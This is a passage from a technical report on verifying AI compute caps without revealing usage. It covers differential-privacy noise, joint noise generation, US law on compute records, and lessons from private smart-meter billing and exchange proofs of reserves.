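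An operator near a boundary can leak information this way even with one report a quarter. Suppose A uses 3.1×10^25 FLOP in a quarter and one boundary is at 3×10^25. Next quarter A switches off 500 of its 10,000 chips, a rival hears about it, and A's published range drops. If the other chips were as busy as before, the rival can work out that A's earlier total was between 3.0×10^25 and 3.16×10^25. An operator in the middle of a range could lose the same chips without its published range changing.

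### Noise sized to hide one contributor

Differential privacy avoids these sudden jumps by making the published figure random. Let M be the procedure that turns B's usage records into a published figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ only in one contributor's data, and for any set S of possible figures,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, adding or removing a contributor can make any outcome at most 2.72 times more likely. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular customer had used B's chips could become at most 73% sure from the published figure. A range report does not meet this definition, because at a range boundary one contributor can change the probability of an outcome from 0 to 1.

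The standard way to meet the definition for a total is the Laplace mechanism. The operator first decides how much one contributor can change the total, which is the sensitivity, Δ. It then adds a random number x drawn with probability density

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

If two possible totals differ by at most Δ, Laplace noise of scale b keeps the probability densities they give any published figure within a factor of e^(Δ/b) of each other, or e^ε, where ε = Δ/b. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.41 × b and exceeds a positive amount t with probability ½ × e^(−t/b).

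B's total is 6.2×10^25 FLOP, the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and ε is 1. B might want to hide any customer that used up to 5×10^24 FLOP, or a training run of 3×10^25 FLOP. The last row of the table assumes that B cheated by running at 80% of peak, for a total of 1.24×10^26 FLOP.

| | Hiding 5×10^24 FLOP | Hiding 3×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 7.1×10^24 (11% of B's total) | 4.2×10^25 (68% of B's total) |
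| Chance that B looks over the cap when it is under | 0.03% | 14% |
| Chance that B looks under the cap when it is over | 0.4% | 22% |

The first column is workable because an 11% error is well within the 30% that the European guidelines already tolerate. The second column is unusable, and B would report a negative number about 6% of the time.

A margin for noise wide enough to be fair to honest operators would make the cap ineffective. Suppose the verifier wants an honest operator exactly at the cap to fail only once in a thousand reports. With noise that hides 3×10^25 FLOP, it would have to ignore any reported total below 2.9×10^26 FLOP. B could then run every chip at full speed for the whole quarter with a 0.6% chance of raising an alarm.

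The trouble is that noise protects small contributions, while a cap is about large ones. For a single total, the relative error is

typical error ÷ total = 1.41 × (largest hidden contributor's share of the total) ÷ ε

To keep the error at 5% with ε = 1, the largest hidden contributor can account for at most 3.5% of the total. The US Census Bureau could add noise to its 2020 tables and still publish useful national figures because each person was one of about 330 million. But a frontier training run might account for half of an operator's compute in a quarter, and it is also what the verifier is looking for.

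Large customers therefore get little protection from noise meant for small ones. If B adds the noise from the first column, a customer that used 3×10^25 FLOP has an effective ε of 6. The factor is then e^6, or about 400, and an observer who started at 50% could become 99.8% sure that the customer was included in the total. Statisticians usually clip outliers, counting at most Δ for anyone. Clipping at 5×10^24 would cut 2.5×10^25 FLOP of this customer's usage from B's total. This would bias a survey only modestly, but under a cap it would create a loophole for the largest customers, whose usage matters most.

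Adding up the operators' compute doesn't help either when there are only three. To hide whether B took part, the noise would have to cover B's full capacity of 1.56×10^26 FLOP, so the typical error would be about twice the joint total of 1.09×10^26 FLOP.

An exact verdict on a cap can't be differentially private. If B's other customers used 9.8×10^25 FLOP, a customer with another 5×10^24 would change the verdict from "under" to "over" with certainty, and differential privacy doesn't allow one customer's data to do that. The parties have to accept either that leak or some wrong verdicts. For a legal limit, the leak seems clearly better. B can prove that its exact, hidden total is under the cap, and add noise only to figures that nobody needs exactly.

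Heim and colleagues suggest some suitable uses, such as tracking national trends in compute use or its environmental impact. If a country's operators did 10^28 FLOP in a quarter, noise that hid a run of 3×10^25 FLOP would change the total by only about 0.4%.

### Reporting more than once

Each noisy figure uses up some privacy. If B publishes several figures that include the same contributor, their ε values add up, which is why people call ε a privacy budget. The simplest attack is to ask for the same total repeatedly. If B draws fresh noise each time, averaging 100 answers cuts the typical error from 11% to about 1%. B should draw the noise once and repeat the same answer.

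B can't reuse an earlier answer for a new quarter. A customer that uses up to 5×10^24 FLOP in every quarter of a year appears in four reports, so its ε for the year is 4 and the factor is 55. To bring the yearly ε back to 1, B has to use 0.25 per quarter, which raises the typical error to 45% and the chance of a false breach to 7.6%. A customer that rents chips in only one quarter doesn't have this added privacy loss, because it appears in only one report.

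Daily running totals are worse, because work done on the first day counts in all 90 of them. If B adds separate noise to each running total, the noise in each has to be 90 times as large. B does better to add noise to each day's usage and then sum the noisy days, since each piece of work then affects only one noisy number. The last running total still contains 90 separate errors, which partly cancel, so its typical error is about 9.5 times that of a single report.

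The tree method, designed for this kind of continual release, puts fewer errors in each sum. B adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 days. The running total on day 7 is the sum of the blocks for days 1 to 4, days 5 and 6, and day 7, so it contains three errors instead of seven. The total on day 90 needs four blocks. But each day's work can appear in as many as seven blocks, so the noise in every block must be seven times as large.

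Here are the typical errors in B's final total, in units of 10^24 FLOP, when the noise hides a customer with 5 units in the quarter. B's true total is 62 and the cap is 100.

| What B publishes | Daily reports | Hourly reports |
|---|---|---|
| One figure at the end of the quarter | 7 | 7 |
| Every running total, each with separate noise | 640 | 15,000 |
| Noisy usage for each period, summed | 67 | 330 |
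| Blocks of periods (the tree method) | 99 | 170 |

The tree method is more accurate only for long series. Its error grows roughly with a power of the logarithm of the number of reports, while the error from summing noisy periods grows with the square root of that number. Summing is still more accurate with 90 reports, but the tree method is more accurate with 2,160. The choice hardly matters for B, since every version of frequent reporting has an error larger than B's whole total. If the parties want noise, B should report once a quarter.

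### Keeping the operator from choosing the noise

Added noise can hide cheating. If B is over the cap, it can redraw the noise until it gets a large negative number, then publish the result as an honest report. The verifier can't draw the noise instead, because it could subtract the noise and learn B's true usage.

B and the verifier can draw the noise together. B commits to a secret random number, the verifier then announces its own, and the sum determines the noise. For example, both might choose numbers from 0 to 999 and keep the last three digits of the sum. If B commits to 653 and the verifier announces 636, the sum is 1,289, which leaves 289. A public table converts each result into a value of Laplace noise. For noise that hides 5×10^24 FLOP, 289 corresponds to −2.7×10^24, so B publishes 5.9×10^25 instead of 6.2×10^25. B can't steer the result because it chose its number before it knew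 the verifier's, and the verifier can't remove the noise because it doesn't know 653.

B also has to prove that it used this noise and the right total, which is easy with signed commitments. In the toy group from earlier, the verifier holds 57, its commitment to the total of 12. If the noise is −2, B commits to it with the random number 4:

4^(−2) × 9^4 = 69 mod 107

The verifier multiplies the two commitments, 57 × 69 = 81 mod 107. B then reveals the noisy total, 10, and the combined random number, 13 + 4 = 17, and the verifier checks that 4^10 × 9^17 is also 81 mod 107. A short zero-knowledge proof shows that −2 was the table's entry for the jointly chosen number.

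The full-speed rule for missing readings should also cover missing reports. Otherwise B, which sees the noise before it publishes, could claim a computer failure whenever the result looks bad. The table needs far more than 1,000 entries. B should also round its total to the same unit as the noise, or the last digits of the published figure can reveal the true total.

When operators A, B and C add up their usage, each could contribute noise to the joint total. An operator knows its own noise and can subtract it, so A and C together could remove two of the three contributions. B's noise alone therefore has to be enough to protect B's customers. If every operator adds that much noise, the error in the joint total is 1.7 times what one contribution would cause.

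### How far the law protects usage figures

An operator that publishes only a range or a noisy figure still has the exact figure, and a government may be able to demand it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines what customer information the US Constitution would let the government require from cloud companies.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but under the "third-party doctrine" it generally doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a caller dials, which the phone company records for its own business. By analogy, Lu concludes that the amendment likely doesn't protect usage logs or records of how much compute a customer bought. Encrypted training data and models would probably still be protected.

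The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts usually allow it to require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to report when a training run happened and how much compute it used would probably pass. A rule that made cloud companies judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes would compel an opinion, and courts might examine it more strictly. Requiring cloud companies to write software that decrypts customers' data would probably be unconstitutional.

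An operator like B most wants to hide a run's timing and size, the details the Constitution seems to protect least. Governments have also wanted more than a FLOP count. A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs, along with the customers' names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses.

Lu's Fourth Amendment argument depends on a cloud company already holding the records. A developer that runs its own data centre hasn't given its logs to anyone, so the third-party doctrine doesn't obviously apply to it. Lu points out that a company that starts monitoring customers only because a law requires it may count as an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then cover its searches. Unlike billing records, signed readings from every chip are a new kind of record, so a challenger could at least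 argue that a mandatory meter makes the company a government agent.

The Supreme Court has narrowed the third-party doctrine since Lu wrote. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's phone location data from Google. After the 6–3 ruling, the doctrine no longer covers location history that phone services collect, according to SC Media's *Supreme Court limits geofence search warrants, bolsters privacy rights* (2026). Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, notes that such records can show where people live, which doctors they visit and where they worship. A company's FLOP total shows nothing so personal, so Lu's conclusion about usage logs probably still holds, though the case for it is now weaker.

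Lu recommends privacy-preserving reporting partly for legal reasons. If a regulator learned only whether a customer had complied, courts might consider the burden on the cloud company lighter, and nobody would have to build a way into encrypted data. But Lu also warns that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the monitoring may be.

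## What did private electricity metering show?

Electricity suppliers faced a similar problem years before AI regulators did. A smart meter records a household's consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, and from about 2010 cryptographers developed ways for a supplier to check a bill without seeing those readings. Their protocols resemble the signed-commitment design for AI chips. One ran on 100 real meters in a laboratory, but no household appears to have used any of the protocols.

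### What the readings reveal

Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2011) point out in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* that fine-grained readings can show when a family gets up, whether they cook breakfast and when they leave for work. In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues used off-the-shelf statistics to extract complex usage patterns without prior knowledge of the household's activities. Defend and Kursawe write in *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid* that someone travelling abroad could use the readings to check whether their spouse had spent the night at home.

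The supplier needs to calculate each household's bill. A yearly total is not enough when prices vary by time of day, and since October 2010 German suppliers have had to offer tariffs that depend on time or load. The grid company needs regional totals to forecast demand and detect theft. Both can do this without anyone seeing an individual household's readings.

*Lessons Learned from Implementing Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Smart Meters* (Defend, 2015) reports that the Dutch Senate blocked two smart-meter bills in 2009 over privacy objections, and that grid companies had to halt their rollout and lost millions in investments.

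### Checking a bill without the readings

*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) describes a protocol in which the meter seals and signs each reading, as the chip does in compute metering, and the customer's computer or phone calculates the bill. The supplier receives the signed commitments, the bill and one combined random number.

Suppose three readings are 3, 5 and 4, with the toy commitments 27, 19 and 12 from earlier, and the prices for those periods are 2, 3 and 1. The bill is 3×2 + 5×3 + 4×1 = 25. Applying the same prices to the random numbers 6, 2 and 5 gives 23. The supplier raises each commitment to its price and checks that

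27² × 19³ × 12¹ = 4²⁵ × 9²³ = 35 mod 107

This works because the supplier knows which price applies to each period. It fails when the price per unit rises with consumption, because the price would then reveal the consumption. For such tariffs, the supplier signs every row of its price table. The customer then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a signed row covering the hidden reading and that it calculated the price from that row.

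Rial and Danezis timed both versions on one core of a server processor, for 1,000 readings, or about three weeks of electricity use.

| | Price depends only on the time | Price depends on hidden consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's proof | 4 milliseconds | 41 seconds |
| Supplier's check | 35 milliseconds | 89 seconds |
| Data sent to the supplier | 250 KB | 10.6 MB |

A FLOP cap resembles the version that needs less computation, with every price set to 1. At the speed of the supplier's check, that processor core would have taken about a minute to combine operator B's 1.8 million daily commitments.

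Jawurek and colleagues put the bill calculation in a small box on the line between the meter and the supplier. The box removes the readings and forwards the bill with the signed commitments. The supplier doesn't have to trust the box, because a wrong bill fails the check. On a laptop processor, creating a day's 96 commitments took 126 milliseconds and checking the bill took about 9 milliseconds. But the protocol transferred about 27 KB of data a day instead of 384 bytes.

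Rial and Danezis reduce the meter's traffic by having the customer's device reconstruct the commitments. The meter and the device derive the same random numbers from a shared secret key, so the meter sends only its encrypted readings and one signature for the whole batch. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter manufacturers, lists a reading as 4 bytes and a commitment as 256.

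Rial and Danezis also warn that a customer could leave out readings, as an operator could. Electricity meters report on a schedule, so the supplier would notice any missing readings. For other uses, they suggest that the meter sign the number of readings at the end of each period.

The supplier is also a risk, because it usually provides the meter. It could choose the starting value for the meter's random numbers and later use that value to open every commitment. To prevent this, the meter can sign plain readings, as in the second design for chips, and leave the commitments and proofs to the customer. An operator that buys its chips from a rival state would have the same worry about the manufacturer, which is a good reason to prefer that design.

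### Regional totals and a second meter

*Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid* (Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2011) proposed four protocols for adding up a neighbourhood's readings. All of them use masks that cancel in the sum, but they also use a separate meter on the line that feeds the neighbourhood, and AI metering has no equivalent.

Suppose three homes use 3, 5 and 4 units, and their masks are 20, 11 and 22. The masks add up to 53, which counts as zero in the toy group. Each home sends 4 raised to the sum of its reading and mask, mod 107, so the grid company receives 56, 29 and 53. Their product is 44 mod 107. If the feeder meter shows 13, the company tries 4¹³, which is 69, and then 4¹², which is 44. The homes' readings add up to 12, close enough to the feeder's 13. A large gap would suggest a leak or theft. Real groups are far too large for anyone to recover an arbitrary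 exponent, but the company knows roughly what the total should be and has to try only a few hundred values.

This check detects cheating that signatures can't. Kursawe and colleagues note that physically bypassing an electricity meter is common. A bypassed meter still signs accurate readings, but only of the little power that flows through it. The equivalent in a data centre is running work on unregistered chips. No feeder meter for FLOP exists, and the nearest substitute, metering the building's power supply, gives only a rough figure because the energy used per FLOP varies.

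The feeder meter also creates a privacy problem if one household opts out, because the grid company can subtract the others' total from the feeder reading and learn exactly what that household used. Kursawe and colleagues call this perverse, because the most privacy-conscious customer ends up with the least privacy. An operator that stayed out of a joint sum would be exposed in the same way if the verifier had another source for the overall total.

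Analysts can still answer detailed questions from group totals. Kursawe and colleagues simulated a million meters in 1,000 groups, with two kinds of household that had different average consumption. From the group totals and the number of each kind in every group, a standard regression recovered both averages with negligible error in under a millisecond. This is useful to a grid planner with thousands of groups, but compute metering with only three operators would give the regression almost no data to fit.

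### Noise that the customer can reclaim

Even a correct bill can reveal a customer's consumption on a particular day, if that was the only day they were home that month. *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates* (Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial, 2016) describes a way for customers to hide this by paying a random amount extra.

In one example of metered computing, a company installs 10,000 processors at an intelligence agency and charges $0.12 per hour for each processor in use. The agency doesn't want its bills to reveal how much it computed on a particular day. The table shows the average extra cost per year at ε = 0.1, a setting at which one period's usage can change the odds of most bills by about 10%.

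| What the agency hides | Extra cost with monthly bills | Extra cost with one yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Any single hour | $144,000 | $12,000 |
| Any single day | $3.5 million | $288,000 |
| Any single week | More than paying for full use | $2.0 million |

Hiding a day's usage on monthly bills costs a third of the $10.5 million a year it would take to pay for every processor around the clock. The protection is also weaker than ordinary differential privacy, because the extra payment can never be negative, so a very low bill rules out high usage. Danezis and colleagues put an upper bound of 2ε, or 20% here, on the chance that a bill reveals this much.

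The rebate lets the customer recover most of the overpayment. The supplier holds a commitment to the customer's balance, which is the net overpayment so far. Suppose the agency owes $400,000 in June and pays $500,000. The hidden balance becomes $100,000. In July it owes $450,000, pays $380,000 and proves in zero knowledge that the balance, now $30,000, isn't negative. The supplier knows that the payments cover the costs but doesn't know either month's true bill.

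Rebates work less well for a compute cap. If B over-reported its usage in one quarter and subtracted the difference from the next quarter's report, its true usage in the second quarter could exceed the cap while its published figure stayed below the cap. The scheme could work for a limit on total use over several years. B would start with a hidden allowance and prove after each report that some of it remained.

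### Paying for AI requests from a hidden balance

In 2026, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, *ZK API Usage Credits*, applied a similar idea to people who pay for AI models by the request. A customer deposits money once, then sends requests without saying whose deposit covers them. Each request comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the customer owns one of the deposits and that

requests so far × maximum price − refunds so far ≤ deposit

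The count includes the new request. After answering, the provider signs a refund for whatever the request didn't use. Refunds matter because costs vary so much between requests. One commenter had to keep more than $5 available for each request, although the average request cost about a cent. At those prices, a $100 deposit would cover 20 requests without refunds and about 9,500 with them.

To deter customers from spending the same credit twice, each request uses a numbered ticket and reveals one point on a secret line that is different for every ticket. The line's height at zero is the customer's secret key. One point reveals nothing about the key, but two different requests with the same ticket reveal two points, which let anyone work out the line, find the key and take the deposit. For example, if the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), the line rises by 3 for each step and its height at zero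 is 7, so the key is 7.

A commenter who had worked on payment channels doubted that this penalty makes a sound payment system. The provider would collect its money only periodically, perhaps after ten requests, so a customer could make nine, deliberately expose its own key and try to claim the deposit before the provider did. Others objected that the deposit itself is public and that providers can link requests by their timing and content. One company had built a simpler system in 290 lines of code, in which customers sign each request with the wallet that paid. This system gives up anonymity, which its developers considered acceptable for most customers.

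Unlike the electricity protocols, this scheme could address the problem of a developer splitting a training run among several operators. If a regulator gave each developer a single hidden allowance of 10^26 FLOP, operators A, B and C could each demand proof that enough of it was left before accepting a job. They would need a shared list of used tickets, but nobody would have to add up usage by customer. The scheme's weak point is that an operator working with the developer could sign refunds for computation it had performed. A developer with its own data centre also wouldn't have to ask anyone for permission.

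### One hundred meters in a laboratory

The aggregation protocols got furthest in practice. The manufacturer Elster ran one on its meters, and the computation for each reading took less than a second. Defend and Kursawe then tested the protocol on 100 Elster meters, with funding and laboratory space from the Dutch grid company Alliander.

The cryptography put little load on the meters. In a group of 50, each meter needed 9.1 seconds to set up its keys and 97 milliseconds to mask a reading, and the processor's average load rose from 30.02% to 30.11%. Defend and Kursawe estimated that groups could grow to about 300 meters before masking interfered with the meter's other work. The rest of the system was much slower. Fetching six readings from each of the 100 meters took about seven minutes, nearly all of it spent on the serial line and in the utility's central software. That software also sent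 all the group keys in one message, which limited a group to 27 meters.

The test covered the simplest of the four protocols, in which the meters compute their masks with an ordinary hash function. It was chosen because a masked reading is the same size as a plain one, so the existing message format didn't have to change. But Kursawe and colleagues considered it impractical to prove that a meter had computed such masks correctly, so everyone has to trust the meter. Operators of AI chips would rather have provable masks than an unchanged message format, and they can probably have them now that proving a hash takes little compute.

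The protocol also needed every meter to respond, because one missing reading made the others unusable. Hoepman (2017) pointed out that meters crash in practice and proposed protocols that tolerate a limited number of failures. In *AggFT*, Eibl, Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Küpçü (2021) still found existing protocols unsatisfactory when meters or connections failed.

Defend and Kursawe also ran the billing protocol on a meter and found it efficient. They left it out of the larger test because it would have required major changes to the meters' communication software. They had also struggled to find a strong use case for it.

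### Why utilities didn't adopt the protocols

Defend and Kursawe named a field trial as a possible next step. They attributed the slow uptake mostly to organisational problems rather than cryptography. Too many of the utilities' processes relied on individual readings, and aggregation couldn't replace them all. Standards bodies disliked adding options, especially complicated ones. Decision-makers had read in newspapers about a different, much more computationally demanding kind of encryption and assumed that these protocols were impractical too. Defend and Kursawe spent more time on marketing than on the tests, and made their first breakthrough when they explained the protocols with Lego bricks.

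Utilities also want to control every part that the grid depends on. Kursawe and colleagues report a fear that a supplier might be unable to replace a failed component that belonged to the customer. This counts against any protocol that relies on the customer's own device for critical monitoring. All of these reasons come from people who wanted utilities to adopt the protocols, so the utilities themselves might have given others.

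Governments answered the privacy objections in simpler ways. Britain first considered having a trusted party collect the raw readings and add them up. Its early rules let suppliers take daily readings unless the customer objected, and half-hourly readings only if the customer agreed. The regulator has since moved towards having half-hourly data collected by default to settle the wholesale market. In the Netherlands, a revised law let households refuse a smart meter, and grid companies by default read installed meters only about every two months.

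Germany relied on hardware. Its federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, specified a certified gateway that controls which data leaves the home and can apply a time-of-day tariff itself, sending out only the totals. Rial and Danezis had argued against having the device calculate bills because that makes it more complex, harder to certify and in need of an update when tariffs change. But Germany's choice left little room for their alternative. Defend and Kursawe explain that a gateway has to understand the data it lets through, so masking the readings before they reach it defeats its purpose. Putting the protocol inside the gateway would have required a demanding certification.

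### How well does the comparison hold?

Households and compute operators both have a reason to under-report, since households want low bills and operators want low readings. The arithmetic of private electricity billing also applies to compute metering. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later extended private billing to customers with several meters, which is closer to the case of an operator with thousands of chips.

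Electricity meters are a poor match for AI chips. The utility usually provides the meter, and the law requires it to be certified as accurate. A household has little to gain from extracting its meter's key, because it can falsify only its own bill. B controls 20,000 chips in its own building and employs engineers who understand them. If they found a way to alter one chip's counter, it would probably work on all the others. Rial and Danezis assume that the meter resists tampering, which is reasonable for a certified box that protects one family's bill, but tamper resistance is the hardest part of the problem for AI chips.

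Adoption might be easier for AI chips, because one company designs most of them and operators replace them every few years. Utilities had to fit the protocols into an international standard and into millions of cheap devices from many manufacturers. But the larger test did not include the billing protocol, which suggests that a meter has to support the protocol from the start.

The lack of demand is the more serious warning. Households and suppliers live under the same government, which could make rules on who may read the data and punish suppliers that broke them. An AI company and its own regulator are in much the same position. Rival states have no common government to enforce such rules, so the failure of private billing is weak evidence of whether they would want the cryptography.

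## What did cryptocurrency exchanges' proofs of reserves show?

A cryptocurrency exchange usually pools its customers' coins in a few large accounts and keeps a private database of who owns how much. With a proof of reserves, it tries to show that it holds at least as much as it owes, without publishing anyone's balance. Anyone can see the coins on a public blockchain, so the harder part is proving the debts, which cryptographers call the proof of liabilities. The exchange has to add up millions of balances from its own private records, and it has a reason to make the total too small. An operator under a compute cap similarly has a reason to understate a total drawn from its own private records.

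### A tree that adds up balances

In 2011 the exchange Mt. Gox tried to reassure sceptical customers by moving about 420,000 bitcoins in one transaction. This proved that it controlled the coins, but it also exposed its addresses and the size of its business, and it didn't show how much it owed. Mt. Gox later collapsed after losing more than $450 million of customers' assets, as Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015) recount in *Provisions*.

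The bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed the method now known as a Merkle sum tree for proving how much an exchange owes its customers. Each entry at the bottom of the tree holds one customer's balance and a hash of the balance, the customer's ID and a random number. Each node above holds the sum of the balances in the two nodes below it and a hash. Suppose four customers have balances of 3, 5, 4 and 8. The two nodes above them hold 8 and 12, and the root holds 20, which is the total the exchange owes. To check that the total includes her balance, the customer with 3 receives her neighbour's entry (5) and the other pair's node (12), then recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.

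This shows the customer that somebody has exactly 5, that two other people have 12 between them, and that the exchange owes 20. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that someone could open many cheap accounts to see more of the tree. If the exchange regularly publishes a new root, everyone can also track changes in the total it owes.

Maxwell's tree also had a flaw that cryptographers found later. In the version that Dagher and colleagues describe, each node's hash covers the node's own sum and the hashes below it, but not the two separate sums below it. If two neighbouring customers had balances of 3 and 5, the exchange could put 5 in the node above them, tell the first that her neighbour has 2, and tell the second that his neighbour has 0. Both customers' checks would pass. If the exchange did the same all the way up the tree, it could publish a total of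 8, the largest single balance, instead of 20. Including the two lower sums separately in each node's hash fixes this.

### Hiding the total as well

*Provisions* replaces the visible sums with Pedersen commitments, so its proof of liabilities closely resembles the signed-commitment design for chips. The exchange publishes a commitment to each customer's balance and proves that each balance lies between 0 and 2^51, a range wide enough to cover all the bitcoin that can ever exist. Each customer checks her own commitment, and anyone can multiply all the commitments together to get a commitment to the total balance.

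To prove its assets, the exchange picks a large set of addresses from the blockchain, including its own, and proves that it knows the private keys to some of them without revealing which. It commits to the total amount held at the addresses whose keys it knows. Finally, it proves that its assets cover its debts, so outsiders learn that the exchange is solvent but not how big it is. Deng and Clark (2026) describe a newer system, Xiezhi, that aims to hide the same information and the number of customers.

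Binance and OKX, the two exchanges that have documented their systems best, hide much less than *Provisions* does. They keep individual balances private but publish totals for each coin. A compute operator most wants to hide its total, so *Provisions* is a closer model for compute metering than the exchanges' systems.

### What the exchanges prove about each account

FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 and couldn't repay its customers. Binance published a Merkle tree the same month. The entries were plain hashes, so the tree didn't reveal balances, but it didn't prove the total. Binance also acknowledged that an exchange could hide a fake account with a negative balance in such a tree. If the exchange in the earlier example added a fifth account with a balance of −7, its total would fall from 20 to 13, and all four real customers would still find their correct balances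 in the tree.

In February 2023 Binance added zero-knowledge proofs to its proof of reserves. For every account, its circuit checks that the published totals include the account's balances, that the account's net value isn't negative, and that the exchange updated the tree correctly when it added the account.

The rule has to apply to an account's net value because customers borrow. Suppose a customer deposits $10,000, borrows two coins worth $1,000 each and sells one of them. Her balance in that coin is now −1, so a rule against any negative balance would reject her account even though it is still worth $10,000.

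Allowing negative balances in single coins gives an exchange a new way to hide debts. It could invent an account that holds $10 million of an obscure token and owes $10 million in bitcoin. The account's net value is zero, so it passes the check, and the exchange's bitcoin debts appear $10 million smaller. The exchange's debts in the obscure token appear $10 million larger, but that token may be easy to obtain. Binance's current code, *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency* (2023), tracks the collateral behind each account's debts to counter what Binance calls a "dummy user attack".

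OKX's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes a circuit that makes similar checks and also verifies that the sums don't wrap around. The circuit keeps what each customer owns and owes as two separate non-negative numbers, which makes mistakes less likely.

Metering needs fewer of these checks, because the chips write and sign the entries, whereas an exchange writes its own.

### What it cost to prove millions of accounts

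These are some of the few published figures for the resources needed to prove a sum over millions of private entries. Binance's time is an estimate from when it announced the system.

| System | Accounts | Hardware | Proving time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Provisions* prototype (2015) | 2 million | One server with two processors | A few hours | Under 20 GB |
| Binance (2023) | Tens of millions | 1,000 servers with 32 cores each | 2 hours | One small proof per 864 accounts |
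| OKX, first version | About 25 million | Nine 64-core machines | 36 hours | 1.2 GB |
| OKX, second version (2024) | Not stated | One 10-core machine | 3 hours | About 500 KB |
| Backpack (2025) | 750,000 | One Mac with an M3 Pro chip | 8 minutes | Under 500 KB |

The number of OKX accounts comes from *Notus* (Xin, Haghighi and colleagues, 2024), which gives a figure of 45 million for Binance. The last row comes from *PoRv2* (Obici, 2025), which describes software that the security firm OtterSec built for Backpack, a smaller exchange.

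Binance split its customers into batches of 864, with room for 350 kinds of coin per account, and needed about 110 seconds to prove each batch. At $0.56 per server-hour, it expected to pay about $1,000 for all customers, or roughly 0.002 cents each. OKX cut the computation needed for proving from about 20,700 core-hours to 30, mainly by switching to faster proving software. The new software proves batches of 1,024 accounts, then combines 64 proofs at a time until one remains.

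According to the notes for an earlier version of Binance's *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency*, one 32-core server can prepare about 850 accounts per second for proving, so preparing 30 million accounts would take almost ten hours. Rebuilding the tree to check it would take another seven hours.

At Binance's 2023 speed, one server could prove B's 1.8 million daily readings in about 64 hours, for $36. Backpack's Mac would take about 19 minutes. B might need less time, because each reading is a single number, while these systems handle many coins per account. But the exchanges have no signatures to check, so their figures don't help estimate the time for signature checking, the part of B's proof that takes the most computation.

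### Flaws in the deployed systems

The security firm Hacken found a critical flaw in Binance's circuit four days after the launch. The circuit multiplied each debt by the coin's price and checked that a customer's debts didn't exceed her assets, but it never checked that the price was within a sensible range. A very high price could make the product wrap around. If numbers wrapped at 53, as exponents do in the toy group, a debt of 10 coins at a price of 16 would be worth 160, which wraps around to 1. An invented account with assets of 2 would pass the check.

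Prices are public, so outsiders should have noticed an absurd one. But a related overflow would have let an exchange change the price without anyone noticing. It could then have used fake debts to reduce the liabilities it proved. Binance accepted Hacken's correction, which added the missing range check. This is another under-constrained circuit, like the switch that an operator could set to −3.

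*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reported cruder mistakes in the older liability proofs of several high-profile exchanges. Some exchanges used the outdated hash function SHA-1, or kept only 8 bytes of each hash. Finding two inputs with the same 8-byte hash takes a few billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Others didn't guarantee that each customer's ID was unique, so an exchange could show two customers with the same balance the same entry and count it once. For chips, the equivalent safeguard is a register that lists each signing key once, with no two chips sharing a key.

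Binance's proofs also use Groth16, so Binance could forge them if it ran the secret setup alone. In 2023, Binance said it was working on a setup that many parties would run together. *Proof of Reserves from Polynomial Commitment*, a post on the forum of the Binance-associated blockchain BNB Chain, calls a new setup "challenging in practice" and announces a replacement that would reuse existing setups. In March 2025, Binance's public code still included a program for generating the keys.

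### What a valid proof left out

*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes that an exchange can leave accounts out of its proof of liabilities and still produce a valid proof. OtterSec's software prints a warning that it can't guarantee the proof includes every customer.

An exchange may also have debts that aren't customer balances, such as loans from other firms. Its assets are uncertain too, because a friendly lender could move coins to the exchange just before the snapshot and take them back afterwards, or use its own keys on the exchange's behalf. Dagher and colleagues consider this problem fundamental, because being able to use a key doesn't prove ownership of the coins. Their method can still stop two exchanges from counting the same coins. Each exchange publishes a code for every key it used. The code doesn't reveal the address, but the same key always produces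 the same code, so a shared key's code appears in both lists. This works only if all the exchanges take their snapshots at the same point in the blockchain.

The French accounting firm Mazars stopped all its work for cryptocurrency clients weeks after Binance hired it, citing concerns about how the public understood proof-of-reserves reports, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants. In March 2023, staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned investors in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* that the reports weren't audits and gave no "meaningful assurance". They said that the procedures probably ignored liabilities and wouldn't reveal borrowed assets, and that in some engagements the exchange's managers chose what the outside firm would check. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has also warned investors not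 to treat the reports as a substitute for audits.

Exchanges still publish proofs of reserves voluntarily, and some do so more regularly than others. OKX released its 28th consecutive monthly report in February 2025, with Hacken as the outside verifier. Crypto.com has published only one report, in December 2022, and in late 2026 it still claimed to be working with Mazars on more, according to *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (Wise, 2026).

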